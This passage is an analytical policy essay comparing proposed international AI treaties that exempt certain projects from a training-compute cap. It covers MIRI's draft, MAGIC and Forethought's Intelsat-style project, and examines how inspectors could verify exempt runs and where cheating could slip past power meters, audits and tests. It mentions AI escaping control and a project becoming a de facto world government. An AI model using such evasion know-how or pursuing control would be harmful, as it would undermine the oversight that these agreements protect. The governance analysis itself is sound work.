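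In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty, in which the threshold triggers supervision instead of a ban. Developers above it would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. This removes most of the need for exceptions, because a medical project would have to prove that it was safe, and its purpose would make little difference. But the treaty depends entirely on the audits, because it permits a training run when auditors find nothing wrong. MIRI's cap works even if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

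*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, would forbid the development of superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI that improves other AI at machine speed and AI that can break out of its environment. Other powerful systems would need a licence, and the rules would limit how generally intelligent they could be. A protein model could easily stay within that limit even if its training run was large. The medical language model would have trouble here too, because the limit applies to what a model can do, not the purpose its owner declares.

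MIRI's draft is the only one of the four that allows training above a fixed cap for applications such as driving and medicine. It is therefore more generous to these industries than a plain cap, but also more open to disputes about which projects belong to them.

### What the cap would cost, and how long it would hold

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's drawbacks include forgoing beneficial AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that no government accepts anything like that risk from nuclear power. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller, or that a pause would merely move the work to secret laboratories, will weigh these drawbacks very differently. The exceptions reduce the drawbacks but don't settle this disagreement.

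The exceptions preserve more of AI's benefits when people can name those benefits beforehand. Driving and medicine are on the list because everyone already knows that AI is useful there. When GPT-4 was in training, nobody could have applied for an exception for the groundbreaking mathematics that general models have since produced. An exceptions clause will tend to protect established industries that have a recognisable product and staff to apply. The draft's catch-all for other activities "deemed safe" helps only if the director-general is willing to approve a large training run for a benefit that nobody can yet describe, which is close to what the agreement is meant to prevent.

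Training computation is also a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, and treat computation as an available proxy.

Epoch AI projects that a fixed threshold will apply to a large number of models over time unless regulators raise it, whereas MIRI's technical body would more likely have to lower its thresholds as methods improve. Each reduction would bring more universities and companies into the tier that requires two governments' approval. In an emergency, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, for up to thirty days before the Council has to approve it. A project could therefore lose its exemption for being small at short notice.

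Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of this year's Claude models has made this objection more pressing. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training and calls it "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on verifying computation. A reply points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the Claude models.

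A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of these models. MIRI's cap is a hundred times lower, so it would have stopped any that came close to 10²⁶, though Anthropic says that many used considerably less. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, better methods could close that hundredfold gap in a little over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold, which would shorten the time to two years and seven months.

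Article VIII is meant to prevent this. If its research rules cut the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, closing the same gap would take more than eleven years. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore last a decade or only a few years, depending largely on whether officials can tell research on an application from research that improves AI in general. Existing models can now do a good deal of that research themselves, on chips the agreement allows people to keep running.

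## Exempting a single project or a group of states

MIRI's exceptions depend on what a model is for, so officials would have to argue about what terms like "medical" and "application-specific" cover. Other plans avoid that argument by exempting a single project or group of states, which may train systems forbidden to everyone else, for any purpose. An inspector who finds a very large training run then only has to establish whose it is.

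### MAGIC, the only builder above the cap

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes exempting a single project, MAGIC, from a treaty limit on AI training. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The treaty would ban everyone else from training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same level as MIRI's cap, and governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would face background checks, prison for leaking secrets and a ban on similar work after they left.

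MAGIC's researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, then move to the best available, rather than try to build the most powerful model as soon as possible. They would look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits, and would move on to more capable systems only after proving these safe. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence. They might also have to keep their best results from MAGIC's own members because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, a leaked method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest existing models much more capable.

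Everyone could still build narrow AI, and the members would share what MAGIC produced, starting with scientific results such as medical discoveries. But those first results would come from narrow systems, most of which drug companies could build themselves below the cap. The forty hospitals would be worse off, because their run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the limit. In some versions, MAGIC would lend computing power through a "compute bank" and monitor how borrowers used it. That might suit the hospitals, but MAGIC would then have to judge applications, much like the technical body in MIRI's draft.

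In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposes that MAGIC also set the cap and lower it as training methods improve. Companies working below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to prove to MAGIC, or to a regulator it had certified, that their systems were safe. Because every reduction in the cap would enlarge MAGIC's own monopoly, MAGIC would have a conflict of interest, and a separate body should set the cap instead.

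Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) does not mention MAGIC and bans both military and civilian work above the cap. But Article VI would have a future agency research "highly powerful" systems and let it lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It is hard to see how the agency could get that evidence without training anything above the cap, so the treaty may need an exemption that its text does not contain.

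### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, including a draft treaty. The project would build AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and eventually superintelligence. The plan is based on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites.

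The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later.

Members would invest in the project and receive a share of the profits. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained forbidden models or attacked members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

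The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values it should have, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, so the rest of the world, with 33 per cent, would fall just short of the share needed to block a decision.

The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note leaves out the requirement for six founders, and a drafter should put it back. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, those shares would carry no votes. Unless the treaty fixed each country's votes separately, the United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote, which is enough to take every major decision alone.

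Forethought is inconsistent about what developers outside the project may do. In its summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but its draft treaty requires the project's approval only for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers of those runs must also accept oversight to check that their models are not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research, the same test as in Forethought's separate proposal on dangerous capabilities. Under the draft, companies could still sell coding agents, assistants and drug-discovery models. They could also buy shares in the project or compete for contracts to build its systems. The hospitals' run would not need approval because it would use less than 1/500 of the threshold compute.

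The threshold is so high that the project might not have much of a monopoly. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than a tenth of the computation set by the threshold. The project is allowed to change the threshold and would probably have to lower it immediately.

Forethought also wants to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down all of them. Each founder would also hold part of an encrypted model. This could use Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a curve. Just as any two points determine a straight line, any six determine a polynomial curve of degree five. If each of the nine founders holds one point, any six can recover the key, while five learn nothing about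 it.

This protects the model only while it is stored. Once six founders have unlocked it, its parameters are in the memory of a running data centre, quite possibly an American one, and only the shutdown switches still protect the other founders. Forethought doubts the US government would accept those switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same plan, suggests that each founder might instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share.

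### What the first Intelsat shows

The United States had the technology to build the Intelsat satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to work with partners largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent from allies. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from the American company COMSAT and let members set up separate systems. Intelsat's near-monopoly never covered military satellites, which armed forces ran themselves.

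Forethought's proposal copies the promise to renegotiate, with permanent terms for the AI project due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the 1960s, delay strengthened the allies' bargaining position, since everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. With AI, delay might instead strengthen whoever controls the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project's board would decide what the AI systems obey, and if those systems quickly led to superintelligence, other governments might be unable to overrule the board.

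Forethought cites this possibility to argue for temporary terms, because people would design better permanent ones after more thought and with AGI's help. But by then the United States might not need to honour its promise. The allies would do better to settle at least the limits on American votes before the project nears AGI, while it still needs Dutch machines and Japanese materials to make chips.

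The table compares both plans with the compute cap treaty and MIRI's draft, neither of which exempts a builder by name.

| Plan | Who is exempt | From what | Who controls the exemption | What others receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international consortium | A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Its member states | Members share its results; states that stay out face chip export controls |
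| Intelsat for AGI | The project, and developers it approves | A rule against other training above 10²⁷ FLOP | The United States on most questions, with other founders on major ones | Countries in good standing share 10% of the equity and can buy access to some models |
| Compute cap treaty | Nobody by name, though an agency would study powerful systems | A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The future agency could lift the cap | A promise to work out how to share benefits |
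| MIRI's draft | No fixed builder; particular projects can apply | A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A technical body, with a US and a Chinese veto | Existing models, and smaller runs with approval |

### The case for an exempt project

A cap with no exempt project gives up every benefit that only larger models can provide, including benefits nobody has thought of yet. An exempt project could pursue these benefits without naming them in advance, as MIRI's draft requires applicants to do. It could also give governments a reason to join. Most countries have no chance of building a frontier model, so they would exchange a right they cannot use for a share in the results and perhaps some influence.

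An exempt project also gives governments a way to end the cap. If safety methods improve, somebody has to test them on more capable systems before governments can sensibly let everyone build such systems. Without an exempt project, the first tests might begin only when the cap ends, in many companies at once. Researchers can learn a good deal from models below the cap, so this argument is weaker in the early years and grows stronger as they run out of things to learn from those models.

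Forethought adds that a project well ahead of everyone else could pause without losing its lead, and thinks that even a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable. To build that lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The plan would therefore speed up AI at first. Forethought accepts this in return for more control later, but MAGIC's founders never would.

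### Does it matter who builds it?

The strongest objection to exempting a builder from the cap is that its work is either too dangerous for anyone to do or safe enough that others should be allowed to do it too. If nobody knows how to build these systems safely, an AI that escapes control will be just as dangerous whether a company, an army or an international consortium trained it. If the parties instead set the cap so low that training somewhat above it is clearly safe, every government with an important project will want to exceed it, and there will be no safety reason to refuse.

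A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend in public. People may accept that nobody can build such a system, even to cure cancer. But if those with an exemption build it while telling other governments it is too dangerous for them, those governments have every reason to start their own projects.

In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the exempt project to alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold by working together. They also expect the project's leaders to keep approving research because they would see that as their job. A director of MAGIC might have to refuse promising proposals for decades, whereas NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on its last flight in January 1986 after postponing it three times that month, and engineers at Chernobyl destroyed their reactor later that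 year in a safety test they had already failed to complete three times.

Two disasters are weak evidence of how often managers give in to such pressure, because people rarely remember the launches that managers rightly cancelled. But in both cases, the people who wanted to go ahead also had the power to do so. An outside body with no stake in the project's success would find it easier to refuse each new step, which is another reason not to let MAGIC regulate itself.

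The argument that the builder's identity makes no difference holds only if a training run is either safe for everyone or safe for no one. Some runs may be safe for a careful builder but not for a hurried one. Since the 1980s, the World Health Organization has let only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, keep live smallpox virus. The virus is equally deadly everywhere, but two guarded stocks are safer than dozens. The last person to die of smallpox caught it in 1978 at a medical school in Birmingham, England, that housed a smallpox laboratory. The precedent also supports the critics, because governments have repeatedly postponed destroying the two remaining stocks, largely so that research could continue.

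A single project might reduce the risk because it could guard its models better than a company with thousands of customers, could wait for safety research without losing sales, and would face no competitor above the cap. If five competing companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. One project with the same skill would have a 5 per cent chance, and a more careful one might have a 2 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show that much of the gain could come from having fewer builders.

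However, a cap that nobody may exceed would remove the 2 per cent risk as well. The exempt project is much better than a race but less safe than a cap that holds. If the comparison with alchemists is right, careful work would not bring the risk near 2 per cent. The choice depends on how far careful work can reduce the risk with present knowledge, and on whether governments would keep to a total ban for decades. If they would abandon a ban that offered them nothing, an exempt project might be necessary to have any cap at all. In that case it should resemble MAGIC, which stops when it cannot prove its models safe, rather than a project that begins by building the largest models it can.

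Forethought has become less sure of its plan. In notes to the later version, the author gives more weight to the chance that AI research will speed up less dramatically, or that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### Two classes of states

Any exempt project divides countries into those that control it and those that don't. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets five states keep nuclear weapons that the other parties have given up. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population, but would hold 67 per cent of the project's equity. Forethought concedes that most of humanity would have too little say, but defends the arrangement as perhaps the best that the US government would accept.

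MIRI's early text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also creates two classes of states, because only parties may carry out supervised AI work or own the relevant chips. But a state can gain these rights by signing the treaty, whereas a country that joined Forethought's project late could buy equity but never become a founder.

The United States has tried sorting countries this way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that let a small group of allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, limited most other countries and largely excluded rivals such as China. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May, before most of them had taken effect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry, among the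 countries whose AI ambitions depended on more computing power. A founding group chosen by Washington would probably offend the same countries.

China is the most important state to include and the hardest. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing MAGIC together, and suggest Singapore as a site partly because it has good relations with both. Forethought would encourage China to join but presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies and leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase. Starting with allies is quicker, but if China stayed outside, the project would still be in a race and would lose much of its safety advantage. Finke estimates the American lead at about seven months, which would leave the project little time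 to pause.

States outside the project could also build a rival, as the Soviet Union did in 1971 when it set up Intersputnik to compete with Intelsat. Intersputnik stayed small, but China has a better starting position in AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with headquarters in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposal with 14 other AI agreements and bodies and found no existing global organisation that was open to any state, had no test of political values and focused on development. In June 2026 WAICO still had little more than a name, a host city and a purpose. But if a club of nine rich democracies had a monopoly on the best AI, other countries would have a strong reason to join WAICO.

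Allies might leave as well. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries outside the American and Chinese camps, to build a frontier project together, as European countries did with Airbus. Under a cap, the countries behind each such project would want an exemption for it, and each exemption the parties granted would reduce the safety gained from having a single builder.

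Forethought offers outsiders money, access and promises. Countries in good standing could buy the use of some models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the 10 per cent, half of which would be divided equally among them and half by population. If the project made a hypothetical $1 trillion a year, Nigeria would get about $1.7 billion, or $7 per person. The United States would get $520 billion, or roughly $1,500 per person, though it would also have paid for most of the project. Members would decide which countries were in good standing, so a country could lose its share through a vote in which it had almost no say.

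The project would also promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. Forethought considers this reassurance important because a government that feared domination might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up or bomb the data centres. But if the project became powerful enough to dominate other countries, nobody could enforce the promise. Excluded states would get more from concessions that take effect earlier, such as data centres on their territory, inspectors inside the project and payments that begin before the first large training run. They would also be safer with their own shutdown switches, but the founders would then have to accept that a rival could stop the project.

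## Checking that exempt work stays within its exemption

Without exemptions, inspectors enforcing a cap on training have a fairly simple job, because any run above the limit breaks the agreement. Once the parties exempt the forty hospitals, a run above the limit is no longer evidence of cheating. Inspectors have to check whether it is the run the hospitals described, because the same chips could be training a commercial assistant.

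Enforcing a cap mostly requires measuring how much computation a data centre does and distinguishing training from other work. Enforcing an exemption for medicine also requires examining the model or its data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) classes this as a separate, more detailed kind of check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the security features of today's chips cannot support such a check unless the inspector sees the customer's code or data.

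In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) borrows a comparison from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stationary and looks like little else, so other states can monitor it from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who wants to know which must enter a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. A large AI data centre is nearly as easy to find as a silo, but finding out what it is used for is as hard as it is with a fermenter.

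### Before training: declarations and approved methods

Suppose the hospitals have received an exception under MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues). Their run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 53 days on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. Before it starts, the hospitals declare its purpose, code, data and size. The draft also lets inspectors approve a set of small changes in advance, so that the engineers don't have to stop and ask each time.

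The stated purpose of a training run reveals little that is secret, but it is almost no proof that the run is exempt. The training data are better evidence. If one document in a thousand dealt with a forbidden subject, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one in a million did, the chance would be 0.3 per cent, even though the forbidden text could amount to some 3 million of the run's 3 trillion tokens. Software can search all of the text, but only for what its programmers thought to look for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore expect their methods to work for a rule that applies to 90 per cent of a frontier model's data, but not necessarily for one that applies to all of it.

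The inspectors also need to check that the hospitals trained the model on this data, which they can do by repeating parts of the run. The hospitals save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors pick some of these intervals at random. For each one, they start from the earlier copy and check whether the declared code and data produce the later one. If the run has 1,000 intervals and the declaration is false for 200 of them, repeating ten would have about an 89 per cent chance of revealing this. If it is false for only ten, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Repeating ten intervals would take sixteen H100s about a month.

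For this, the inspectors need a data centre that the hospitals and all the governments trust not to leak anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, calls that "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the problems that still need work. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device that would help by recording a short cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later request the data behind a fingerprint and confirm that it is the original, without having kept a copy of anyone's medical records. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

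Under MIRI's draft, the inspectors also compare the hospitals' code with a list of approved training methods. An unlisted method would suggest that someone had done restricted research. This check needs no new technology, but the inspectors have to read the code, and they can learn little about the model's purpose from the methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests listing permitted subjects for post-training, including medicine. The inspectors would learn more from checking subjects, since they could see whether a set of practice tasks taught diagnosis or software engineering.

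### Measuring what the chips do

During training, inspectors can compare how long the chips work with how long the declared run should take. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the hospitals' run needs about 1.26 million chip-hours. If the electricity meters showed 2 million, the unexplained 740,000 would be enough for another run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The meters show how much computing power the hospitals have without exposing patient data or code. The weak point is the assumed speed, because according to Baker and colleagues, chips use anywhere from under 1 to around 90 per cent of their capacity, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up.

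Power readings cannot rule out hidden work either, because the same amount of electricity can run a few operations that use a lot of energy or many that use little. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an inspector could not rule out. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's whole declared capacity. When inspectors could repeat the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent of that capacity. If the same fraction applied to the hospitals' chips, hidden work could still reach about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP over 53 days, well over twice MIRI's limit on post-training. This is an upper bound, and a cheat might manage much less. Even with good meters, inspectors could rule out a second model of the same size more confidently than a smaller one.

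Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, got better results by comparing the current a chip draws with recordings of permitted work. The system flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than a hundred false alarms an hour, though inspectors could combine the signals from chips doing the same job. The method also depends on the recordings being made honestly, and the test used only one chip and a model about 600 times smaller than the hospitals'.

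The larger difficulty is that the hospitals are allowed to train models, whereas Kimpson's experiment treated all training as forbidden. Its permitted work was running a finished model or leaving the chip idle. The experiment did not test whether measuring the current can distinguish training on medical journals from training on software manuals, and there is little reason to expect that it can.

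A chip could also sign a statement about which program it has run, without revealing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that current versions of this feature do not support work spread over several chips, but frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that occupy thousands of chips for several months. The hospitals' run is smaller, so an exempt project may need a licence yet be too small for some of the checks to work well.

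### Testing the model

Inspectors can test copies of the model during training. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would do this at its own facilities or other monitored ones. Other governments might receive a summary of the results but would not get the model unless its owner agreed.

A medical model of this size will have other abilities too, so general ability alone cannot be a reason to stop it. It is more useful to check whether the model is better at AI research, hacking or work with pathogens than the models that everyone may already use. If it isn't, it adds little danger, whatever its owners intend. The inspectors should agree with the hospitals on acceptable scores before the training run, and should repeat the comparison after a serious attempt to retrain the model.

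Passing the tests is weaker evidence of compliance than failing them is of a violation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that such tests cover only known threats and cannot confirm that a developer followed the agreed training procedure. Cryptographic proofs could confirm this, but they still require far too much computation to be practical.

The inspectors could test the model without either side revealing much to the other. The hospitals would encrypt the model and the inspectors would encrypt their questions. Both would send these to a program that they had examined and that returned only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues warn that someone could probably hack the existing hardware.

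### Inspectors on site

According to AMC Insights (2026), thirty American inspectors spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, checking that no truck left with a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles but not enter the plants. This was enough because a missile needs a large truck. The hospitals' finished model takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits on a memory card, so inspectors would have to work inside.

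AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would walk through each other's leading AI companies and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. They could ask an engineer why a job needed so many chips and who had requested it. The answers would be better evidence of the job's purpose than any meter reading. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could start without new technology because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes.

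The drawback is that they would see almost everything, including how the company trains its models. MIRI's draft instead proposes permanent auditors for selected projects that are hard to tell from restricted research, which might well include the hospitals' project. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a lot this way, but METR had the company's consent and did not work for a rival government.

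### Later training and copies

The hospitals' exemption covers one training run, but the model will last long after that run ends. MIRI's draft lets anyone do further training below 10²² FLOP without telling the inspectors. That is enough to train a model of this size on about 17 billion more tokens, over fifty times as many as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. A licence should therefore require the hospitals to report any further training of the exempt model, however small, and to have the model tested again afterwards. This would reveal little confidential information, since the inspectors already know the model.

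Inspectors can enforce the rule only while the model stays on computers they know about. Limits on outgoing data would help keep it there. Suppose doctors ask the model 10,000 questions a day and each answer takes 4 kilobytes. A connection limited to the 40 megabytes a day needed for those answers would take nearly fourteen years to send out the model's 200 gigabytes. Inspectors could measure how much data left the building without seeing the doctors' questions. They would also need guards or cameras, since somebody could carry a copy out by hand.

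A related limit, which Scher and Thiergart find especially promising, slows the links between groups of chips so that the chips can run trained models but cannot take part in a large training run. Inspectors could not use it during the hospitals' exempt training, which needs fast links, but they could impose it on the day the training ended.

### Whistleblowers

Employees know things that no instrument can measure, such as why a manager wanted a particular dataset. MIRI's draft would cancel contract terms that forbid employees to report violations, ban retaliation against those who report, and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send staff to an office that the inspectors control, so that an employer cannot tell who has reported something. If staff reported only violations, and only to the inspectors, little other company information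 would leak.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and tips contributed to roughly $2 billion in US securities fines in 2023. How well they would work for AI depends on how many people know about a violation. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With five people, it would be 5 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the comparison illustrates why whistleblowers are a better safeguard against misuse of the original training run than against a small team that retrains the model afterwards.

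### What would justify stopping the hospitals

Inspectors will often find something odd that has an innocent explanation, such as a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to investigations, pauses and partial penalties. For the medical model, a drafter could write the grounds for each step into the licence.

| Check | Reason to ask for an explanation | Reason to stop |
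|---|---|---|
| Data and code | More non-medical text than the hospitals declared | Undeclared data on dangerous pathogens, or an unapproved training method |
| Repeated intervals | Small numerical differences | The declared code and data do not produce the saved model |
| Chip time | More chip-hours than expected | A large excess that remains after a second measurement |
| Capability tests | Unexpected skill at programming | Better at AI research than any freely usable model, or real help with making a pathogen |
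| Inspectors and staff | A job with no clear medical purpose | Falsified records or a concealed job |
| Later use | A late report of a minor update | A copy on undeclared computers |

The threshold for a pause can be fairly low, because the hospitals can resume from the last saved copy. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, a week's pause would cost about $340,000. Waiting may do much more harm. As Daley points out, detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

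### How exempt work leaks

A project can drift out of its exemption even if nobody lied at the start. Inspectors have the best chance of catching a company that labels a general project as medical. They would notice that most of the data had nothing to do with the declared task, that few doctors worked on the project, or that the customers were banks. They could not detect that a sponsor was paying for a real medical model mainly because it would also be good at other things.

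If the hospitals later retrained the model for another purpose, the training would show up in the logs and chip time of the declared computers, and the model's test scores would change. Once a copy is on computers other than the declared ones, inspectors have very little evidence to work with. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and the methods that Baker and colleagues describe are mostly unsuited to work on that scale.

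Research that carries over is the hardest leak to stop, because it may not involve any files. An engineer who learned how to keep a large training run stable on the hospitals' project will remember it in the next job. MIRI's draft would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they work, and *Article IX* on the book's website would also have their whereabouts tracked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, so monitoring them is feasible, though it is a lot to ask of people who have done nothing wrong. Inspectors might notice that half of a medical team had moved to the same AI company, but not what the team had taught its new colleagues.

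If inspectors suspect that exempt work has moved to a secret site, the draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Drafters should remove that veto, at least for sites connected to an exempt project.

### Publishing an exempt model

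If the hospitals publish the model's parameters, most of these checks stop working. The licence can forbid any use outside medicine, but nobody can inspect everyone who downloads the model.

They would have good reasons to publish the model. A clinic with a poor internet connection could run it locally, and independent scientists could look for errors without asking permission. Publication would also end the argument about secrecy, at least for the model itself. Under MIRI's draft, the parties have to tolerate models that are already public, but they can still choose whether a new one is published.

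They should treat publication as permission for anyone to use and change the model for any purpose, and approve it separately from the training. Before approval, inspectors would try to retrain the model for forbidden tasks, using more computation than most users could afford. Inspectors could test only the retraining methods known at the time, and someone may find a better one a year later. If the model failed, the hospitals could publish a version without the dangerous knowledge, as EvolutionaryScale did with its protein model, or keep the model on secure computers and let clinics send it questions.

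### The secrecy objection

Companies object that inspectors would reveal the companies' methods to competitors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of similar concerns about proprietary information. Armed forces worry more about what inspectors could infer from harmless-looking records. Daley explains that a series of summary reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and that future AI may extract still more from stored data. A state that fears this will release less, which leaves its rivals less certain and makes them demand more access.

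AI Frontiers replies that companies leak anyway, through hackers, bribed insiders and employees who change jobs. This is partly true, but theft is slow and uncertain, and the thief may not know which results matter. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, evidently because it thought it still had secrets worth protecting. The argument is also a weak justification for letting foreign officials see patients' records.

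Better technology is a more promising reply, but much of it is unfinished. Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. MIRI's draft does not meet this standard because, although it protects data at the training site, it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. A French hospital's inspection reports would therefore go to both governments. The aim is to let each power reach its own conclusions, but for exempt civilian projects a short finding would often be enough.

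*Article VII* on the book's website accommodates armed forces and intelligence agencies by allowing lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, as does MIRI's latest draft. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find this unfair. Lighter monitoring also relies most on automatic checks, the least mature kind, at the sites where governments have the most to hide. This could create a gap like the one that lets naval reactor fuel leave nuclear safeguards, unless the parties require chips to stay off when nobody can verify their use.

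*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that refuse any instruction that would break a treaty. Inspectors might then need to see less of what a government asks its agents to do. But they would still have to confirm that the government was running only those agents, and the proposal would not help them judge what a new model is learning.

Even with perfect instruments, governments would have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree on this and other points, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI may similarly exempt military data centres because they cannot agree on how to inspect them.

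Governments could start testing verification methods before they negotiate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A medical project would be a good first trial because it resembles a frontier training run but involves few military secrets, so the hospitals involved would mainly need to protect patient privacy.

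## Granting, renewing and ending exemptions

Inspectors can report whether the forty hospitals have kept to the terms of their exemption, but somebody has to grant the exemption and later decide whether to renew it. The rules for those decisions matter about as much as the wording of the exemptions, because a lenient council can approve many requests even under a narrowly worded clause.

### Who applies and who has to prove what

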